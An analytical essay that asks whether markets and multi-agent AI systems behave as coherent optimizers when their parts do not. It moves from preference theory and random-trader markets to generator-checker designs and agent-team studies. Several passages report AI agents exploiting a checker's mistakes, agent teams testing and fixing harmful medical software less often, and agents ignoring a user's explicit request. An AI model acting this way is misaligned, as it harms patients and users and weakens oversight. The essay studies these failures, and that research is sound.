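Wentworth shows that any preferences without cycles can be represented by a committee of utility maximizers with vetoes. If there are finitely many options, a finite committee is enough. The pizza example needs two members.

A market resembles such a committee, since nobody can make a trader accept a deal. It also has a hidden variable, the distribution of wealth. Suppose, for example, that two traders have 100 between them and can buy apples and pears from outside at 1 each. One spends 90 percent of her money on apples, the other 10 percent. If the apple lover has 80 of the 100, the pair ends up with 74 apples and 26 pears. If she has only 20, it ends up with 26 apples and 74 pears. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so an outsider who knew only those would see one market making two different choices. Past trading may have decided who has the 80. The market cannot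 choose between the two distributions, because whoever would lose by a change vetoes it.

This is Gorman's problem again, but Wentworth draws a different conclusion from it. Economists usually treat the lack of a representative consumer as a flaw in their models. Wentworth treats markets as the standard example of a system that nobody can exploit, and reasons that if markets have no utility function, other systems under competitive pressure may not have one either.

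### Whether traders would close the gaps

Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, first replied to Wentworth, in a dialogue based on their conversations, that the outsider is looking at the wrong outcomes. A market's preferences may depend on who gets the apples as well as how many there are. If so, the apparent hidden variable is part of the outcome.

Wentworth answered that the market will still pass up sure gains. Suppose an outsider offers two deals. The first would take 10 from Ann and give 30 to Ben, and the second would take 10 from Ben and give 30 to Ann. Ann vetoes the first and Ben vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, each would be 20 better off.

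Soares denied that competent traders would pass up the money. Ann and Ben would agree to take both deals, and if the gains were uneven, one would compensate the other. Even if only one deal would arrive, with equal chances of either, they could agree beforehand to accept whichever came, for an expected gain of 10 each. Soares conceded that their utility functions alone don't settle how to split such gains, because the functions have no common scale. The traders also need some shared idea of what is fair.

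Wentworth later argued that gaps of this kind tend to close. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), he discusses an AI that is supposed to have no preference about whether anyone presses its off switch, but the reasoning also applies to the pizza committee. Suppose the committee prefers a large mushroom pizza to a small one but ranks neither against pepperoni. It has an even chance of starting with a small mushroom pizza or with pepperoni. It commits in advance to swap once, trading small mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for large mushroom, depending on which it has. It still has an even chance of ending with pepperoni, but if it ends with mushroom, the pizza is now large, which is a gain by both members' standards. The committee also now appears to rank large mushroom above pepperoni and pepperoni above small mushroom, with no gap left. Traders would make such a commitment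 through a contract.

Thornley objects to the claim that an agent must close the gaps in its preferences or be exploited. He examines the theorems people usually cite for this claim and finds that none of them proves it. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four axioms. Completeness is one of the four, so the theorem assumes what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

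One money pump targets agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has A, prefers it to a slightly worse version called A−, and does not rank B against either. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, but its preferences do not force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that gave up A for B would then refuse A−, so no pump of this kind would work on it. Following the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided they are transitive and it can foresee the offers.

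A reader replied with a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every switch and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences must avoid cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing utility. An agent that can put a price on every switch also has no gaps in its preferences to begin with.

Petersen turned this idea into a formal choice rule. His agent considers all the plans open to it and may follow any acceptable one, unless a better plan was available earlier. He proves that such an agent is both opportunistic and unexploitable. He also argues that some gaps in its preferences remain however many choices it faces. A reader objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off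 toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

Thornley later accepted a version of the reader's point. An agent that plans to avoid money pumps acts as if it had completed its preferences, at least when it faces a money pump. He defends his position by arguing that this process can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse a preference the agent already has.

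These positions are closer than the titles suggest. Wentworth mostly describes existing systems, while Soares mostly describes what highly capable agents would do and agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. Whether a market closes its gaps depends on whether its traders can foresee the offers, make binding agreements and agree on how to divide the gains.

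### When the traders are random

ZI-C programs can't do any of those things. Thornley's policy requires a memory of rejected options, Wentworth's commitment requires foresight, and Soares's side payments require someone to negotiate them. Any gains left unrealized in a ZI-C market remain until someone else collects them.

The programs also lack the stable preferences that the debate assumes. Wentworth's committee members maximize utility, and the committee makes the same choice whenever it faces the same offer from the same position. If a unit is offered at 40 to the ZI-C buyer with a value of 70, the buyer's next bid will be high enough only 44 percent of the time, so the same market with the same holdings may trade on one occasion and not on another. The programs reliably refuse only trades at a loss, which keeps the total from falling but does not rank the remaining options.

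The laboratory market is simpler than Wentworth's in that a trader's value for a unit does not change as the trader gets richer, so the distribution of wealth does not affect which trades the programs make. When Gode and colleagues gave random traders two goods, both wealth and chance affected the outcome. Runs that began with the same traders and holdings ended at different points near the contract curve. Different random numbers were enough to cause this, whereas choices in Wentworth's market differ only when its history differs.

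Adding a few purposeful traders could change the outcome considerably. A single reseller can buy at 40 and sell at 90. If several compete, each has to offer sellers more than 40 and charge buyers less than 90 to get the business, so the gap should narrow even though the random traders quote as before. Kirzner required only that some participants act purposefully, and a handful of resellers might be enough to give the market the single price it lacked.

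### Describing, predicting and explaining

Someone who calls a market an optimizer may be describing its results, predicting what it will do in new situations, or explaining how the results came about. The evidence for each claim is different.

Describing an efficient market as a single optimizer often works well. The statement "These traders achieved 98.7 percent of the maximum surplus" is true and compact, whatever produced the figure. Similarly, w/(2p) accurately describes average demand in Becker's crowd.

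Economists who defend rational choice theory usually want it to explain choices as well as describe them. In *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2009), Moscati and Tubaro set out these economists' argument that although real people do not consciously maximize a utility function, we can explain their choices as if they did. In *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011), Moscati and Tubaro survey six experiments that used Becker's random consumers as the rival hypothesis. They conclude that the as-if defense is weak in several senses and has had a bad influence on how researchers design such experiments.

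Two models can agree on every case anyone has tried and disagree on the next one. Becker's crowd and the maximizer of √(xy) make the same average purchases at every price and every income. But suppose each customer has 100 to spend, X has a price of 2, and the shop limits each customer to 20 units of X. The maximizer buys 20 instead of 25. Random shoppers, who pick any point on what is left of the budget line, buy between 0 and 20 and average 10, so the optimizer model, which was exact without the limit, now predicts twice what they buy.

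Markets of random traders fail similar tests. If a market's objective were to maximize surplus, a price ceiling just above equilibrium would give it no reason to change its behavior, yet in Gode and Sunder's simulation such a ceiling lowered the average price. Surplus barely changed, so the optimizer model still predicted total surplus well, though not the price. The model does much worse when traders get only one turn to quote. An agent trying to maximize surplus would adjust its quotes to the single turn, but ZI-C programs quote exactly as before, and LiCalzi and colleagues' market of 200 traders lost about half of the possible surplus. How well the model predicts surplus therefore depends on the trading rules.

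The optimizer account is weakest as an explanation. The random quotes, the no-loss rule and the matching rule completely explain the rise in total surplus, and the budget explains the slope of Becker's demand curve. Adding an objective explains nothing more in either case. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations*, draws this lesson from Becker's paper, though Becker meant to defend standard theory. Becker had shown that demand curves slope downward whether or not anyone maximizes, and Shalizi thinks it strange to conclude that economists may go on assuming that people do. On his reading, the constraints that institutions place on behavior are what matter, and different institutions would produce a different economics.

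An objective can still help explain a market's efficiency if people pursued it when they chose the trading rules. If the people who run an exchange tried several sets of rules and kept the one that produced the most surplus, then their pursuit of surplus is part of the reason the market is efficient, even if the traders who use those rules today are as random as ZI-C programs. Gode and Sunder defend "smart" trading rules along these lines.

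## Whether an AI system can look coherent when its parts are not

Many AI systems now combine several models, or several copies of one model, with software that passes work between them. Such a system might pursue a goal as consistently as a single optimizer would, even if none of its parts is an optimizer with that goal.

The ZI-C market shows that a coherent whole can lack rational parts. Its total surplus was close to the maximum, although no trader maximized anything. But one counterexample does not make rational parts unlikely in other coherent systems. The market resembled an optimizer only in its total surplus, and only under favorable rules. A system that kept reaching the same goal after its rules and surroundings changed would be much better evidence of an optimizing part. The ZI-C traders were also not entirely ignorant, since they reliably refused to trade at a loss. And a language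 model may compare options and plan ahead, which a ZI-C program cannot do.

Coherent parts can also form an incoherent whole, as they did with Ann and Ben's shopping. AI researchers have found examples of this, and of coherent wholes with incoherent parts.

### A generator and a checker

An invented example shows how unreliable parts can make a reliable system. A generator answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time, and each try is independent of the others. A checker accepts or rejects each answer, and the generator tries again after every rejection. If the checker never makes a mistake, the chance of success within k tries is

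1 − 0.9^k,

which is 96 percent for 30 tries. A user would see a system that nearly always finds the right answer. Yet the generator is usually wrong, and the checker cannot produce an answer at all.

Now suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5 percent of wrong ones. On each try, there is a 10 percent chance that the answer is correct and accepted, and a 4.5 percent chance that it is wrong and accepted. So only 10/14.5, or about 69 percent, of accepted answers are correct.

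| Tries allowed | Perfect checker: correct | Faulty checker: correct | Faulty checker: wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 25% |
| 30 | 96% | 68% | 31% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 69% | 31% |

More tries can make up for a poor generator but not for a poor checker, and a poor checker does more harm as questions get harder. If the generator is right only 1 percent of the time, a system with a perfect checker still has a 95 percent chance of finding a correct answer within 300 tries, but only 17 percent of the answers that the faulty checker accepts are correct.

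The generator's answers correspond to the random quotes, the checker to the no-loss rule, and the retries to resampling. The faulty checker is like a no-loss rule that uses the wrong value for a unit and so lets some losing trades through.

One limit of the analogy is that the checker has to recognize a correct answer to the whole question. A trader's veto depends only on that trader's own value or cost, and nobody in the market has to know which allocation is best. So although neither part of the AI system optimizes by itself, the checker does contain the standard that the system appears to pursue.

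There is also nothing like displacement when only one answer is correct, but it appears when acceptable answers differ in quality. Suppose 10 percent of the generator's answers are worth 100, 30 percent are worth 60, and the checker accepts both kinds. The search ends at the first acceptable answer, so accepted answers are worth 70 on average, however many tries the system allows.

Unlike ZI-C programs, which do not learn to get around the no-loss rule, a generator trained on the checker's verdicts might learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. If the share of wrong answers the checker accepts then rose from 5 to 20 percent, only 36 percent of accepted answers would be correct.

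*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that the company Isotopes AI has built on similar principles. The system has more than 50 agents, including critics that can veto another agent's work and send it back to be redone. The company reports that the system caught over 90 percent of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6 percent.

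Vijayaraghavan and colleagues rely on several imperfect critics that make different mistakes. In the invented example, a second checker that also accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, independently of the first, would raise the share of correct answers from 69 to 98 percent. The second checker would add nothing if both made exactly the same mistakes, which is a reason to use models from different providers, as the company does.

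### AI systems built as economies

Some researchers have built markets inside AI systems. In the 1980s, John Holland designed systems in which simple rules bid for the right to act, and each winner paid its bid to the previous winner. A rule could therefore earn money by making it possible for another rule to do something useful. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) also wanted to give each module credit for its contribution, but judged that Holland's systems had never achieved their goal.

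Eric Baum's own version was the Hayek machine, described in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). The market price of using an agent comes to estimate the reward that will follow, and the agent with the highest estimate acts next. The machine learns by adding useful agents, eliminating poor ones and refining its price estimates. In tests it rearranged simulated blocks, for example to copy a stack. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that it solved more complex problems of this kind than any earlier learning algorithm.

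Baum writes of giving each agent the "motivation" to improve the whole system. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes the agents in such designs as programs, not utility maximizers. On that description, the motivation comes from the rules about who gets paid and who stays in business.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite Gode and Sunder as evidence that intelligent behavior can emerge in markets, but their own design caps each bid at the agent's wealth, which is a true budget constraint rather than a no-loss rule. An agent can overpay, and the market corrects this only gradually, as the agent runs out of money. Their more ambitious design, with many goods, assumes a procedure that computes equilibrium prices and gives each agent its best bundle at those prices. It therefore skips the step Gode and Sunder studied, in which traders find one another through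 bids and asks.

In Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, the components do optimize. Each learns to bid so as to maximize its own profit. The highest bidder acts, pays the second-highest bid, and then sells the resulting situation to the next bidder. The value of winning is

immediate reward + γ × the next winning bid,

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later payments. Suppose a task takes two steps, the second step earns 10, and γ is 0.9. The component that can finish the task bids 10 for the chance. A component that can set up the second step expects to receive 10 for it, so it bids 9 to go first. A rival whose action leads only to a reward of 4 bids 3.6 and loses.

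Each component also has a copy that values the same things, so the second-highest bid equals the highest and no money disappears between steps. Chang and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every component to bid the long-run value of its action to the whole system, meaning no component can gain by bidding differently on its own. If they all bid this way, the system acts optimally. The proof shows how many local objectives can add up to one global objective, but not that components without objectives could do the same, or that learners will find the equilibrium.

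*Economy of Minds*, by Qi, Qu and colleagues, describes a successor to the Hayek machine that is closer to the random traders in one respect. Its agents all use the same language model, whose weights never change, but have different prompts. Each agent enters with a fixed bid slightly above its rivals'. The winner pays the previous winner and collects any reward. Agents that run out of money disappear, and a generator creates new ones by altering successful prompts or correcting failed ones.

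An agent can gain or lose money without understanding why. If it bids 5 and its work regularly attracts a next bid of 8, it gains 3 each time. If the next bid is only 3, it loses 2 each time, and a starting balance of 10 runs out after five rounds.

After training, a population of agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, each with limited abilities, solved 57.0 percent of problems on a mathematics test, up from 15.9 percent. A single agent with full access to the task solved 51.9 percent. But 57.0 percent was the population's best result, and Qi and colleagues report a mean of 43.9 percent, so its lead over the single agent may depend on using the best case. On a finance test, performance fell when they removed the auctions or either of the two ways of creating agents, so the payment and selection rules contribute to the result. The agents are not random parts, however, because each is a language model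 that can reason about mathematics.

### Averaging unreliable answers

A checker needs some standard for judging answers. Averaging needs none, because it relies on errors canceling out. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether it makes an erratic model more consistent. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake, and 1 for a model whose answers scatter but are right on average.

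Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question on a test of scientific reasoning and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, suppose a single answer has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3. Its total error is 4, and its error-incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging 32 answers cuts variance to about 0.09, total error to 1.09 and error-incoherence to 9 percent.

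The average is much more coherent than any single answer in it, just as Becker's random shoppers together had the demand of one maximizer. But most of the remaining error is a consistent mistake. If a risk analyst treats consistent mistakes as pursuit of the wrong goal, averaging could make a system look more like an optimizer with a bad objective, even though it reduces total error.

Averaging is also hard to use when an AI system acts in the world, because the system usually cannot return to the starting point and try again. Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. Models therefore most need error correction on long tasks, where repeated attempts are often least practical. The tests used models from 2025. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but not reliably so on hard ones.

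### Coherent forecasts that do not fit together

Suppose two models forecast an election that either a Republican or a Democrat must win. The first gives the Republican a 60 percent chance and the Democrat 40 percent. The second gives the opposite odds. Each forecast is coherent. But if a system takes the Republican's chance from the first model and the Democrat's from the second, it ends up with 60 percent for both, which adds up to 120 percent.

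An outsider could sell the system a bet on each candidate for 60 cents apiece, with each bet paying $1 if its candidate wins. The outsider would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whoever wins. Neither model's forecast alone would make this possible, just as neither party to a ZI-C trade takes a loss when a reseller profits from the gap between two trades.

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures the problem with a quantity called the compositional residual, ε*. It is the distance from the combined forecast to the nearest set of probabilities that obeys all the logical constraints. Here the nearest coherent forecast is 50 percent for each candidate, so

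ε* = √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

Kotawala proves that the sure loss from a combined forecast of m probabilities is at most √m × ε*, with one unit staked on each bet. In the election example, this limit is √2 × 0.14, or 20 cents, which is exactly what the outsider gains. Kotawala also proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent whole for every possible input only if no constraint connects one component's answers to another's.

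To measure how often combining coherent forecasts produces incoherence, Kotawala assigned related questions at random to four mid-sized language models. Each model's own forecasts had already been adjusted to be coherent, so any remaining incoherence came from combining them.

| Relation between the questions | Combined forecasts that were incoherent |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes must happen | 94% |
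| One outcome is the opposite of the other | 66% |
| One is true if either of the others is | 43% |
| One is true only if both of the others are | 33% |

With four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8 percent of the forecasts in the first category were incoherent, but the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072. The larger models reduced the size of the incoherence but not its frequency. Using four runs of the same model did not eliminate incoherence either.

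Averaging both models' forecasts for each candidate would give 50 percent for each. An average of coherent forecasts is always coherent, but this method requires a forecast from every model on every question. Another method needs no further forecasts and moves the combined forecast to the nearest coherent one. When exactly one outcome must happen, this usually means subtracting the same amount from every probability so that they add up to 1.

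Telling the models about the constraint and showing them each other's forecasts helped less. On 20 difficult sets of questions, the average residual fell from 0.519 to 0.298, and none of the combined forecasts became fully coherent. A capable planning model that could consult the specialists eliminated the residual in all 200 of its trials, using about 6.7 calls per question. So coherence can come from either a simple rule or a capable component.

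The rule works only if someone has listed the constraints, and a coherent forecast can still be wrong. The practical harm also depends on who uses the forecast. Repairing the forecast improved returns for a bettor who took the probabilities at face value, but made almost no difference to bettors who corrected them first. Most of Kotawala's evidence comes from randomly assigned questions, not deployed systems.

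### Teams that do worse than one agent

Safety may not carry over from the parts to the whole either. Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams that used the same model. Each team had a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per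 patient.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the catch rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So neither a model's performance alone nor its team's performance on another task predicted how the team would behave.

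The comparison shows that a group can balance two goals differently than the same model would alone. A lower safety score does not mean that a team was less coherent, because a team could consistently put cost first.

On the sepsis task, team members tested the finished software less often than the single agent did, and when they found harmful results they fixed them less often. Across models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, which shrank to 4 after adjusting statistically for whether agents tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. That is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. The adjustment cannot prove the cause, and it explained much less of the gap on the news task.

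Changing the team's structure provides stronger evidence. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with permission to edit any file, raised the sepsis score by about 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to about 32 points. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the whole system.

In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user, as each trader in a market looks after its own interests. The agents shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table compares teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other with a single Opus 5 agent serving every user. Scores are percentages of the best possible result.

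| Shared resource | Team | Single coordinator | Team with new roles or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

The last column shows that the original teams' poor results did not come from a lack of ability. But the improved teams had guidance that the coordinator lacked, so their results are not evidence that teams are better.

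In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and often ignored one user's explicit request. Messages about the request frequently arrived after an agent had checked out. When failed Opus 5 cases were rerun with no changes, the agents honored the request 45.5 percent of the time. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1 percent. Letting only a designated leader check out gave 47.4 percent, almost the same as rerunning with no changes.

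Regrouping the same prompts is a smaller change, but it can also matter. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how they divided their requests. Two versions of the experiment used the same full set of prompts, each containing a number, but grouped them differently. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one.

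With the model labeled Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when members shared a number and 7.25 when their numbers differed. The more popular option received almost the same total number of requests in both cases, 160 and 158 out of 216 respectively. Different numbers helped by spreading the two kinds of request more evenly across groups. A model labeled Gemini improved in the same way, but Haiku chose the same option every time, so different numbers could not help it.

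### Tests modeled on the 1993 experiment

Gode and Sunder changed the traders while keeping the rest of the market fixed. Researchers could do the same with the parts of an AI system to find out where its optimization takes place.

| Change | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize one component | Little change | The system does not depend on that component's choices |
| Randomize every component | Little change | The rules, including any vetoes, do most of the work |
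| Keep the components, change the rules | Performance or priorities change greatly | The rules help determine what the system achieves |
| Change the environment, with learning off | The system finds a new way to the same goal | The existing components and rules can adapt their methods to a goal |
| Change the environment | The system recovers only with learning on | The adaptation depends on the learning or selection process |

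The randomness of the replacement components has to be limited, because replacing a language model's output with random text would break almost any system and reveal little. The AI counterpart of a ZI-C program might choose at random among the permitted actions, or among several answers proposed by the original model. The tester also has to decide whether a veto belongs to the component or to the rules, as with the no-loss rule.

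A system may do poorly after a component is replaced because the original supplied knowledge or memory, not because it was an optimizer. In the invented example, replacing the perfect checker with a coin toss would cut success from 96 to 10 percent, although the checker never searches for an answer. A good result can also be misleading if two components can do the same job, because replacing either one may change nothing, while replacing both would make the system fail.

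The rules and components can also affect how much the other matters.

| Generator | No checker | Perfect checker, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Right 10% of the time | 10% | 96% |
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | Nearly 100% |

The checker adds 86 points with the poor generator but only 10 with the good one, so no fixed share of the system's success belongs to the checker. A researcher who changed only the rules would get a different answer depending on which generator the system used.

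Changing the environment helps distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one whose habits happened to suit its old conditions. Lotfi and colleagues' learning program had only such habits, and it did badly when electricity prices changed. Economy of Minds would be a good system for this test because Qi and colleagues can freeze its population or let agents keep entering and going bankrupt. They found that its accuracy in mathematics reached about 57 percent when training went from easy problems to hard ones, but about 47 percent in the reverse order. This shows that training order affects how the population develops, but it doesn't test whether a finished population can adapt to a new environment.

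None of these studies applied all three kinds of change to one system. Srinivasan and colleagues and Paliskara and colleagues come closest to the second kind, since they kept the model the same and changed how agents worked together. Their results show that the rules matter, but they used capable models throughout, so the results don't show what random components could have achieved.

### Predicting and correcting a system

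Someone trying to correct a system needs to know which part to change. Replacing or retraining a model may solve the problem if that model is the source of an unwanted goal, but if the goal comes from the rules, a new model may behave in much the same way. Appointing a safety lead made the sepsis teams take responsibility for the finished software, and a better generator would have done little to bring that about.

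The distinction between a system and its parts also affects predictions. Tests of a single agent may be a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and test results for a whole system may no longer hold after someone removes a checker or limits the number of retries. A system that gets its reliability from repeated attempts could also fail when its first action is irreversible, even if every component works as before.

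In an economy of agents, the payment rule may be what makes the whole system look coherent. When Qi and colleagues rewarded agents for more efficient computer hardware, the population repeatedly rediscovered the same design pattern, although nobody had given it to them. Deleting the agents that used an unwanted pattern might therefore help only until new agents found it again, and a lasting correction would have to change what the agents were rewarded for.
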